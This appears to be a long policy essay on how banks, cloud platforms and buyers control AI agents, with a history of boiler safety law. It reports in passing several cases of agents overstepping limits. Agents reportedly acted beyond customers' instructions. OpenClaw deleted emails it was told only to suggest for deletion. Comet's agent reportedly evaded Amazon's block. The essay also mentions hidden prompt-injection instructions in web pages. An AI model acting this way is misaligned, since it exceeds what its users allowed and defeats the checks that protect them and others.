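On October 13 Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not admit "just any outside agent" (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). JPMorgan says it stops agents that use customers' login details but supports data sharing that customers have authorized through intermediaries. Three sources describe other banks' measures: Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026); The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which relays reporting by Wired; and Wells Fargo's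 notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*.

| Bank | Policy on outside agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that use customers' login details |
| Citi | Bans logins and transactions by agents, but lets some data-sharing companies read account information |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for their payments |
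| PNC | Restricts transfers and payments by agents it has not authorized |
| Wells Fargo | Since November 24, may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own, and may block some agents |

In *Scoop*, published on the news site Axios on October 22, Mills (2026) reported that banks were finding agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had handed over the password, which breaks most banks' rules. Mills's anonymous sources also described agents that contacted call centers or seemed to act without the customer's instructions. The sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking agents, but the bank replied that it had not seen any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

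The evidence that agents exceeded their instructions is weak. Mills names no customer who lost money, and one bank executive admitted having trouble telling an authorized agent from a rogue one. A bank can't be sure an agent exceeded its instructions if it doesn't know what the customer asked for. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, points out that nobody had verified the most alarming claims, and that the blocks began about a week before the report.

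Senator Mark Warner still called the report "terrifying" and demanded guardrails, according to *AI regulation push gains steam ahead of midterms* (Alexis, 2026). Most people have a bank account, so they can picture this danger more easily than a break-in at a statistics portal.

### Security, liability and cheap deposits

Banks have good security reasons to keep passwords away from agents. An agent with a customer's password can do anything the customer can, and so can a criminal who tricks the agent or steals the password from its developer. Banks built their defenses for people, so an agent that logs in with the right password may look like the customer, according to panelists quoted by American Banker. Reported fraud losses were already growing, reaching $12.5 billion among American consumers in 2024, 25% more than the year before.

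Hong also cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 card records. But those agents attacked the organizations directly, so banning customers' assistants from bank websites would not have stopped them.

Liability is another motive. Under Regulation E, a customer who gave an agent access may have to pay for its mistakes. Wells Fargo's notice says the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as if they came from the customer. According to The Korea Daily, the full terms make the customer liable even if the agent misunderstands or exceeds its instructions, except where consumer law says otherwise. The terms also say the bank has no duty to check whether an instruction is valid.

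A bank can block an agent or admit it under terms like these, but neither makes the agent better at reading bills. Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay a $120 electricity bill and it sends $1,200. Blocking the agent prevents the error, while admitting it under these terms leaves the customer to recover the extra $1,080 from the electricity company.

PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to bear responsibility for such accidents, and compared technology companies to "children with a new toy". Making developers responsible could lead to better agents and would also spare PNC from paying.

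Banks also want to keep their customers' money. Many people leave cash in checking accounts that pay almost no interest, and an agent could move it somewhere that pays more. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, so $20,000 earns $20 a year. At 4% it would earn $800. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

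That is an extreme case, because some customers need the cash at hand and others won't use an agent. But even if only a fifth of the money started earning 3%, the banks would lose more than $9 billion a year. American banks have warned regulators about the threat to deposits.

Consultants who advise banks see a wider danger. An Accenture consultant warns in *The AI prompt that could wipe out banks net interest income* (Abbott) that customers will soon be able to ask an agent to find the best return on idle cash. Daniela Hawkins of the consultancy Capco expects some customers to open their agent instead of the bank's app, according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* If customers stop opening the app, the bank has fewer chances to sell them a mortgage.

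These motives are hard to tell apart because the same restriction serves all of them. Read-only access, which most banks allow or plan to allow, prevents an agent from sending money to a thief. But it also requires a customer who learns of a better savings rate to move the money by hand, and many won't bother. Bank of America's position that a person should approve money leaving an account has the same two effects.

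Banks' treatment of safer agents will reveal more about their motives. In August the German bank Scalable Capital let customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money. An American bank could similarly let a registered agent prepare a transfer for the customer to confirm with one tap. If banks allow this for electricity bills but not for transfers to a rival's savings account, they are probably protecting their deposits.

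The ban may not last. Bank executives told Mills that customers will want to use agents and that banks need a middle ground. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing a standard way for a personal agent to identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. Beliūnas reports that some of the banks now blocking agents are helping Meta design an official way for agents to access accounts, and expects banks to charge for that access. Identification would be a safeguard, but banks could also use it to favor agents that leave deposits where they are.

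### What banks have asked of regulators

Wall Street executives have contacted the Federal Reserve about customers' rapidly growing use of agents, according to a person familiar with the discussions cited by Albu. Regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions. Officials also think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorizes an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong. In September a group of global banks had warned that shopping agents could outpace consumer protections and industry standards (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*).

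Federal guidance gives banks little help with this. The banking agencies excluded agentic AI when they revised their 2026 guidance on model risk. (Model risk is the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model, for example to decide who gets a loan.) On September 2 the Federal Reserve released resources on advanced AI and cybersecurity. By the Dallas Fed's summary, the Federal Reserve expects bankers to pair innovation with "governance, controls, testing and accountability", which doesn't settle whether a bank has to refund the $1,080.

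The banks' known requests are mostly about who pays, and they have said less in public about how developers should build or test agents. A rule confirming that customers pay would settle that question and suit the banks, but would do little to improve agents.

### What a buyer can put in a contract

The banks that shut out customers' agents are investing in their own. Wells Fargo is working with Google to develop custom agents, and one in three financial institutions has set aside money for agentic AI, according to Ilyasov, Singh and colleagues at Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting the technology. A bank can't easily blame the customer when its own agent makes a mistake. In 2023 the federal banking agencies reminded banks that they remain responsible for work they hand to suppliers, and advised them to cover audits, incident reports, liability and termination in their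 contracts.

Suppose a bank wants to buy an agent that reads complaints and issues refunds. Before signing, it sends the supplier a security questionnaire about which model the agent uses, where customer data goes and how the supplier tested the product. Questionnaires are cheap, but respondents can easily overstate their security, as cyber insurers discovered. An audit right is stronger because it lets the bank, or an expert it chooses, inspect the supplier's systems and records.

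The bank can then restrict the agent, for example by letting it read complaints but not loan files and by capping each refund at $100. An agent that wrongly issues ten $100 refunds a minute would still lose $60,000 in an hour, so the bank also needs a limit on the total. A cap of $5,000 a day would stop the refunds after five minutes, but it has to work automatically, which Knight Capital's did not.

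Logs let the bank find out which customers got the wrong refund and why. An off switch lets it cancel the agent's access without waiting for the supplier. The bank may also ask for an indemnity, a promise that the supplier will cover certain losses, such as claims from customers whose data leaks. This gives the supplier a reason to prevent those losses, provided it has enough money or insurance to pay.

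In April 2025 JPMorgan's chief information security officer, Patrick Opet, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, in which he told software companies to give security at least as much priority as new products. Opet wrote that attacks on suppliers over the previous three years had forced the bank to cut off some of them. He asked for products that are secure by default and for continuous evidence that safeguards work, rather than just an annual compliance check.

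One of Opet's examples was an AI tool that organizes calendars and has read-only access to a company's email. Read-only access stops an attacker who takes over the tool from sending anything or making payments, but the attacker can still read confidential messages.

JPMorgan planned to spend about $18 billion on technology in 2025, so suppliers had good reason to read the letter. But the letter set no deadline or penalty. Whether suppliers changed anything depends on what JPMorgan then put into its contracts, which are private.

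### How many companies control their agents

Surveys suggest that many buyers have not used these powers, although most of the surveys come from companies that sell products to fix the problem. SailPoint, which sells software for managing access to computer systems, commissioned a 2025 survey of 353 IT and security professionals. The survey found that 82% of their organizations used AI agents but only 44% had policies for securing them. Eighty percent reported that an agent had done something unintended, such as entering a system without authorization.

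In a 2026 survey by Gravitee, which sells tools for managing agents, only about 14% of organizations said that all their agents went live with full approval from security or IT staff. On average, organizations monitored or secured just under half of their agents. Both results are in line with Deloitte's finding that only one company in five has mature governance.

These numbers are not directly comparable, since a company can have a policy that nobody follows and executives may disagree about what counts as "mature" or "basic". The sponsors also profit if readers are alarmed. Still, all three surveys found that most companies lacked full controls, and executives have some reason to overstate their own companies' controls. Testing the controls would give better evidence, for example by timing how long a company takes to switch off a misbehaving agent.

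Pressure to adopt agents quickly helps explain the gap. Suppose an agent would save a company $200,000 a month and a thorough security review takes three months, so the delay costs the company $600,000. If the review would prevent an expected $300,000 in losses to the company and $2 million in losses to other people, it is worth doing overall, but the company does better by skipping it. A manager whose rivals have already adopted agents may feel even less able to wait.

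Banks face this pressure too, but their regulators can ask to see the review. A bank can also block customers' agents more easily than it can delay its own, because outside agents save it no money and may move deposits elsewhere.

### Where buyers' power stops

A contract protects the people who sign it. If a bank's refund agent sends a customer's complaint to a stranger, the supplier's indemnity may cover the bank's legal costs, but it gives the customer no rights. Buyers care about outsiders who can sue them or take their business elsewhere, so a bank will usually worry more about its customers than about the owner of a website that its agent damages.

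Small buyers have much less influence and usually accept a supplier's standard terms, which often limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. A dental practice that pays $3,000 a year for a scheduling agent could face an $80,000 bill if the agent emails out patient records, and with that limit it would recover at most $3,000. The practice can't negotiate a better deal and probably can't afford an audit. The banking agencies' 2023 guidance acknowledges that some banks also have limited negotiating power and suggests that they negotiate as a group, though someone has to organize the group.

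Large buyers can help small ones without meaning to. If JPMorgan insists on a reliable off switch, the supplier may find it cheaper to give every customer the same switch than to maintain two versions. But secrecy makes this hard for small buyers to rely on. Without anything like the UL label, a dentist can't find out which safeguards JPMorgan demanded or whether the cheaper version includes them.

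### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

The US Defense Department used its power as a buyer to oppose a supplier's safeguards. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems.

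On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

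The government had some reason for concern, since a supplier might change or withdraw a model during a military operation that depends on it. Banks have a similar worry about suppliers that can't keep their services running. But the limits Anthropic wanted would have protected people outside the contract, such as Americans whose messages a surveillance system might read. Those people would bear the harm if the Pentagon rejected the limits, but the Pentagon would lose a capability by accepting them.

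## What cloud and platform companies gain from controlling agents

Banks and government departments can set conditions only for the agents they buy or let in. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can set them for more agents, because many companies run their agents on computers rented from them. The three also sell their own agents, as well as tools that identify, record and restrict agents. They earn money when agents spread, and more if customers worry enough to pay for controls. Amazon has a further interest because it runs a store where other companies want their agents to shop.

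### Controls for sale

Microsoft announced Agent 365 in November 2025. It gives a company's administrators a list of the agents working in its systems and gives each agent an identity, much like an employee's account. An administrator can see which data an agent may open, and can withdraw that access or block the agent.

Amazon's AgentCore, a service for building and running agents, records the steps an agent takes. In December 2025, Amazon announced a feature that checks each attempt to use a tool against the customer's rules. A bank could use it to stop a refund agent from paying out more than $100 at a time. The check runs outside the model, so it would block a $1,000 refund even if the model's reasoning supports one.

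Google's Model Armor inspects the text that goes into and comes out of a model. If a web page contains a hidden instruction to send out a customer's files, the customer can have Model Armor block the instruction or only record it. Detecting such instructions requires interpreting wording, which is harder than comparing a refund with a limit, so some attacks will probably get through.

These products offer much of what large buyers ask for, and they let a dental practice that could never negotiate for an off switch buy one. But customers choose the rules, and they mostly have reason to choose ones that protect themselves. A bank saves money by capping the refunds its agent can give, but not by limiting how often the agent visits other people's websites.

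### What a host can do to an agent

A cloud host can also act against its customer's wishes. It knows who pays for an account, and it can shut down the machine an agent runs on. It may notice one account attacking a hundred websites, even if each site's operator sees only their own share of the traffic. It could then warn the victims, who might otherwise wait months, as Services Australia did, to hear from the developer.

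Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets it suspend a customer whose activity threatens other people's security, but Amazon doesn't promise outsiders that it will. Suppose a host gets an alarm about a customer who brings in $240,000 a year in profit, and one in ten such alarms is correct. A real attack would cost outsiders $5 million, so pausing the account prevents an expected $500,000 in harm. If the customer leaves because of the pause, the host loses $240,000 and saves little, because the harm would have fallen on other people. Bad publicity and the fear of prosecution give the host some reason to pause the account, but perhaps not enough.

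Detection also reduces privacy. A break-in can look like ordinary web traffic from outside, so a host may have to inspect customers' data to detect one, and many customers chose their host partly because it promised not to look. An agent can also run on its owner's computer, as the popular open-source agent OpenClaw does. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's developers built it without safety guardrails. In February 2026, it deleted emails from the inbox of a Meta security researcher who had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval.

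Hosts could help each other by sharing what they learn about incidents, but they have the same reasons as insurers to keep it to themselves. Trout and colleagues want the US standards agency, NIST, to run a voluntary, anonymized database of AI incidents, modeled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

### Who pays under a cloud contract

Like many other software suppliers, the three companies have long limited most of their liability to about a year's fees. Amazon's terms for AI services also make customers responsible for actions they take, or fail to take, based on those services. A third party harmed by the agent has no contract with the host.

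The companies have accepted more liability when it helped sales. In 2023 all three promised, subject to conditions, to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their AI models produced. Fear of such lawsuits was discouraging businesses from using AI, much as fear of a wrong purchase discourages shoppers from using agents. The companies might make a similar promise about agents' mistakes if enough customers refused to deploy agents without one, but those customers would have little reason to insist that it cover harm to anyone else.

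### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

Perplexity, an AI start-up, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It works like Google Chrome but has an optional agent that can shop for the user. According to Judge Smith's appeals court opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), the agent takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

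Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its website, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent can identify itself through its user-agent string, a line of text that browsers send to websites to identify their software. Comet didn't use this string to reveal that its agent was active. Amazon accused it of posing as Chrome, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*.

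Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that the company's AI products could not use its store. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that evaded the barrier. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the agent's identification.

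In October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It said Comet put customers' data at risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon was using its market dominance to stifle competition, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity also argued that shoppers were the ones using Amazon's website and Comet was only their tool, like a browser that fills in an address at checkout.

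On March 9, 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop using its AI shopping bots on Amazon (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The appeals court put the order on hold about a week later and threw it out on August 4. It found that the user, rather than Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers with the agent's help. Judge Smith added that Amazon's interpretation of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

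The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Perplexity noted that Amazon's own expert could not fully replicate the security risks, and Perplexity said it had dealt with them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. Amazon also complained that the agent might not pick the best price or delivery method. The court considered this harm more abstract than the lost goodwill in earlier cases. It also found it unclear how far shoppers would blame the agent, since they had chosen to use it.

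On September 10 the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the August ruling was narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the ruling left open claims based on contracts or negligence, and that an agent acting more independently or communicating directly with a website's servers might still break the hacking laws. Amazon can also still regulate access through its terms of service.

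Amazon took up that suggestion. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the company filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. No court had ruled on the contract claims as of that filing.

Perplexity's successful argument could hurt its own users. If Comet is only a tool that carries out the shopper's intentions, a company can more easily blame the shopper for Comet's mistakes. The court declined to say whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the agent's actions in other kinds of lawsuit.

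### Security and advertising

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the day before it filed the new complaint. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had already said Muse could use passwords without seeing them. Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps and said they should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

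Amazon's security concerns resemble those of the banks, and some are probably sincere. But Amazon also has an advertising business built around people browsing its store, which Digiday put at $56 billion in August 2025. A shopper looking for batteries may scroll past several sponsored brands that an agent would possibly ignore. If agents that ignored ads did a tenth of the shopping, and advertising income fell in proportion, Amazon would lose $5.6 billion a year. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon wanted to "bombard" users with ads. Amazon disputes that advertising is its main concern, according to FindLaw.

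Amazon's terms partly support Perplexity's suspicion. Even an agent that identifies itself must stay on public pages, so it can't use a customer's account to place an order. Developers have a reason to disguise their agents, because identifying them brings little benefit and makes them easier to block. A rule aimed at safety could instead admit agents that meet certain conditions. Shopify, which provides software for online stores, has posted a policy on its merchants' websites that requires purchasing agents to include human review.

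Amazon has also built its own shopping agents. In April 2025 it introduced Buy for Me, which buys products from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. Under Amazon's own principle, Buy for Me should identify itself to those shops and avoid any that object. In May 2026 Amazon combined such features in Alexa for Shopping, which recommends products based on a customer's shopping history. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether advertising affects its recommendations.

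Amazon already sells advertisements in its voice assistant. A customer who asks Alexa+ for a movie recommendation may see sponsored ones, according to Amazon Ads. Amazon Ads also lets other companies' AI agents connect to its ad-buying system, but Amazon keeps out agents that might help shoppers avoid advertising.

This is also a competition problem. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports that critics fear disclosure rules will protect Amazon's own assistant from rivals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it illegally maintains a monopoly, in part by filling search results with paid advertisements. Amazon denies this. Even if the FTC wins, Amazon may not have to admit rival agents, because American courts rarely force a company to deal with a competitor. Amazon may still choose to admit some, since PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens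 Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* reports that it was exploring partnerships while it blocked outside tools.

Trade groups for retailers, airlines, news publishers and software companies filed briefs in the Perplexity case, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

### Which duties the companies would accept

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud hosts to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks must verify theirs. Hosts would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would have done little about an American company's misbehaving agent, because it did not cover American customers and its AI provisions concerned training.

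Microsoft had supported a duty of this kind in a May 2023 policy paper, proposing that hosts of powerful AI models be required to know who their customers are. This is evidence that cloud companies will support some rules that bind them. But the duty would have been cheaper for Microsoft than for a small host, because Microsoft already had large security teams and sold identity software.

Google's proposals to the White House in March 2025 were more cautious about liability. Google argued that a model's developer often can't see or control how a business uses it, and that the business is often better placed to manage the risk. This is sometimes true, since a bank knows more than Google about which refunds are reasonable. But accepting the argument would leave more of the losses with Google's customers, as Google's contracts do. The argument is weaker when Google both supplies the model and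 hosts the agent, because Google can then see more and shut the agent down.

The history of smartphones suggests that selling a platform isn't enough to make a company protect the people who use it. Apple and Google at first left much of their users' data open to app developers. They limited apps' permissions only after several years, multiple privacy scandals and action by the FTC, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. The new limits applied to millions of apps, which shows how much a platform company can change when it has a reason to.

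Under the AI AGENT Act, a draft bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, companies that provide agents would register with the FTC, which would keep a list of trusted providers that meet basic privacy and security standards. The bill would also forbid agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense. Cloud companies could probably accept the register, since they already sell tools that identify agents and Amazon wants agents to identify themselves. Amazon would find the second rule harder to accept, because it could stop Alexa from recommending a worse product whose maker had paid for the placement.

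Genasci Smith and colleagues would go further and give developers and providers a legal duty of loyalty to users, especially in fields such as finance and health. They argue that disclosing conflicts of interest isn't enough, because a shopper can't see the options the agent rejected. The duty would protect users but not outsiders, since an agent can serve its user loyally and still break into someone else's website.

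## How boiler makers came to want a uniform safety code

In the 1910s, American boiler makers backed a safety code that limited how they could build their own products, and they wanted every state to make it law. That went further than accepting a public register of AI agents, which cloud companies might do.

A steam boiler heats water in a closed metal vessel to build up pressure. If the metal fails, much of the hot water turns to steam at once and tears the vessel apart. Boilers exploded first on steamboats and later in factories, and for decades neither owners nor insurers did enough to prevent it.

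### Why the 1838 law did little

In 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The federal government then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and in 1836 proposed a detailed law. According to Mashaw (2008, *Yale Law Journal*), the proposal would have required inspectors to test each boiler at three times its normal pressure.

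Congress acted only after the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing between 120 and 151 people, depending on the account. In July it passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which left out almost all of the institute's technical advice. Every six months, a boat's owner had to get a certificate that the boilers were "sound and fit for use". Federal judges appointed the inspectors, but the owner paid the $5 fee and could often choose a lenient inspector somewhere along the boat's route, so an inspector who failed a boiler risked losing the next fee. In 1840 Senator John Ruggles reported for a Senate committee that some inspectors had issued certificates without going aboard, taking the master's word that all was in order.

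The act relied mainly on punishing people after an explosion. Courts had to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and crew members whose carelessness killed someone faced up to ten years of hard labor. But prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the first decade and won nine convictions. Six of those convicted had their penalties reduced or canceled. Few victims sued, partly because many owners couldn't have paid (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*).

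Insurers did little to protect passengers. Ruggles pointed out that insurance lowered an owner's risk "without abating that of the public". Mashaw notes that by 1842 insurers had stopped covering steamboats against boiler explosions. Owners then stood to lose the whole boat, so they had a reason to be careful, but a passenger's death still cost them little.

### Who pressed for the 1852 law

Passengers had no organization, though petitions reached Congress for years and newspapers covered every disaster. The engineers who ran the boats' machinery did organize. In 1844 an engineers' association in Cincinnati recommended training and government licenses for engineers, and in 1852 one in Pittsburgh petitioned Congress to pass a new safety bill. Some engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months. Licensing would protect passengers from these poorly trained engineers and protect experienced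 engineers from cheap competition.

East Coast boat owners tended to oppose a new law, while western owners wanted to stop paying for inspections. Langlois and colleagues say that owners also supported licensing engineers, and suggest that this may have removed the temptation to hire unqualified ones. A careful owner could then pay for a good engineer without losing business to a cheaper rival, much as the market access rule let careful brokers check orders. In return for stricter inspection, owners persuaded Congress to stop treating an explosion as evidence of negligence.

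In August 1852 the U.S. Congress set up a new system for inspecting passenger steamboats. An inspector had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and pumping up the pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would usually leak or crack during the test without exploding. A boiler meant to run at 110 pounds per square inch had to withstand 165, a margin only half of what the Franklin Institute had proposed. Inspectors could also put one safety valve out of reach of a crew that wanted more speed.

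The inspectors now received salaries and could suspend or revoke the licenses of engineers and pilots. Langlois and colleagues write that the government took over the cost of inspections, while Mashaw reports that the fees went to the Treasury. Either way, an inspector no longer lost income by failing a boiler. A board of nine supervising inspectors wrote further rules. An owner who disliked a repair order could not get an inspector in another district to change it.

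The groups that gained from licensing didn't support every safeguard. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes how engineers fought a safety device that the Treasury Department introduced under the act. Pilots used the licenses against newcomers. Mark Twain (quoted by Mashaw) wrote that an applicant needed the signatures of two licensed pilots. Once every licensed pilot belonged to the same association, the association could keep anyone else out of the trade.

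### Whether the law saved lives

Official figures show 1,571 steamboat deaths in the five years before the act and 315 in the five years after, a fall of 80%. Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which probably exaggerated. In the late 1850s, newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If the earlier count was also twice the true number, deaths fell by about 60%.

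Steamboats had also been getting safer before 1852. Most explosions happened at or near docks, where older pumps stopped feeding water to the boiler because they ran off the main drive shaft, which stopped with the boat. Shortly before the act, many boats installed pumps that kept working while the boat stood still.

To separate the law's effect from this trend, Langlois and colleagues used data from before the law to project how many explosions there would have been without it. For 1853 they projected 9.5 explosions per billion miles traveled by passengers and crew, but the actual rate was 2.2. By 1860 the projected rate had fallen to 3.7, while the actual rate was still 2.2. The law seems to have made a large difference at first and a smaller one later. The 1838 act had no measurable effect. The comparison suggests that compulsory tests by independent inspectors did more than the threat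 of lawsuits and prison, at least when owners had little money and juries were reluctant to convict.

The inspectors wrote in their first annual report, in 1853, that insurers were "far more ready" to cover boats that had passed inspection. They also wrote that many of the law's former opponents now supported it, though the inspectors were hardly neutral.

### Brockton

The 1852 act didn't apply to boilers on land. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, insured factory boilers and inspected them. It had to pay when one exploded, so it had good reason to look for cracks. In 1889 the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted Hartford's standards as its own specifications, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. But Hartford could set conditions only for its customers, and a factory owner could run a boiler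 without insurance.

On the morning of March 20, 1905, an old boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The factory was relying on it while the newer boiler was off for maintenance, according to the New England Historical Society. The four-story building collapsed and trapped workers under beams and machinery. Burning coals started fires, and broken gas lines fed them. *140 Years and Counting*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives the toll as 58 dead and 117 injured.

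Another shoe factory boiler exploded in Lynn, Massachusetts, in 1906. ASME recounts elsewhere that the governor used an inaugural address to demand prompt action. Massachusetts set up a five-member Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. The rules did not end explosions, and in December 1910 one killed 17 people at an ice company near Pittsfield, according to US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA*. But a single accident is little evidence of how many explosions the rules prevented.

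The Brockton victims had some organization. They worked together in one building, and a leather workers' union gave money after the explosion. It is less clear whether unions helped win the law. ASME's histories credit the two explosions and the governor, but ASME is an engineers' society and may have overlooked union lobbying. Massachusetts is therefore weak evidence that a disaster can win protection for people with no organization behind them. The steamboat passengers are a better example, though the engineers helped them.

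Workers gained a place in some later state systems. A bill in the Maine Legislature proposed a boiler board with one seat each for an operating steam engineer, a boiler manufacturer and an insurer. Operating engineers worked closest to the boiler and had much to gain from making it safe, but the bill reserved no seat for people such as the shoe workers on the floors above.

### Twenty-two stamps on one boiler

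Boiler makers wanted to change the law well before Brockton. In the 1890s they complained about the steamboat inspectors' "antiquated laws and arbitrary rulings", according to a report by their association in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes. In another statement, from the Great Lakes Art Database, the association said that some laws were 25 or 30 years old and didn't suit the higher steam pressures then in use. It added that shipowners, insurers and makers of steel plate supported the campaign. The boiler makers wanted consistent rules, but they also wanted fewer obstacles to building more powerful boilers.

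State laws then created a more expensive problem for boiler makers. Ohio followed Massachusetts with its own rules in 1911, and other states did the same, so a boiler that was legal in one state might not be legal in the next. C. E. Gorton, chairman of the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, described seeing a boiler that carried 22 stamps to satisfy different states' standards.

Suppose a company sells 1,000 boilers a year in ten states, and each state's rules require a separate design that costs $2,000 a year, for a total of $20,000. A single strict code might require thicker metal that adds $10 to the cost of each boiler, or $10,000 a year, but the company would need only one $2,000 design. It would spend $12,000 and save $8,000 a year.

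Under a strict uniform code, a small company that sells 100 boilers in one state with lax rules would save nothing on design and pay $1,000 more for metal. Differing state laws therefore gave large, national companies the strongest reason to want a uniform code, even a strict one.

In 1911 Edward Meier proposed that ASME write a uniform boiler safety code. ASME notes that Meier was president of both ASME and a boiler company, and an active member of the manufacturers' association. ASME issued the first edition of the code in 1914 and published it in 1915.

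ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that some manufacturers opposed limits on steam pressure, and several railroad managers wanted separate inspection rules for their boilers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer involved in boiler manufacturing, protested in 1914 against "state control of boiler design" and accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

### What made the code strict

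The boiler makers' support followed a sequence that could recur with other technologies. A disaster leads one state to pass a safety law, and other states then pass different ones. Companies that sell across state lines face the highest costs, so they ask for a single standard. Those costs explain why the companies want the same rule everywhere, but not why they would want a strict one. In the example above, the large company would save $18,000 instead of $8,000 if the uniform code required no thicker metal at all.

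The makers probably accepted a strict code because they needed the states' consent. Massachusetts and Ohio already had their own rules and could have rejected a much weaker ASME code, in which case makers would still have needed separate designs. If Congress had first overridden state boiler laws, as many AI companies want it to do with state AI laws, the makers could have had one rule without satisfying Massachusetts.

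The committee that wrote the code also included people with reasons to want safe boilers. Its chairman, John Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board. Brennan's list of members includes an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer and two boiler manufacturers. The insurance engineer's industry had to pay for explosions, and the manufacturers knew what each requirement would cost. Brennan lists nobody as a representative of workers or of the engineers who operated boilers.

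States then made the code law. The Laws of Maryland, for example, required the state's boiler board to follow the code unless it conflicted with existing state laws. In 1919 state inspection officials formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors so that a boiler with one approved stamp could be sold in many states. By 1924 manufacturers had put the board's stamp on 20,000 boilers. Sections of the code are now law in 49 states and every Canadian province, according to ASME.

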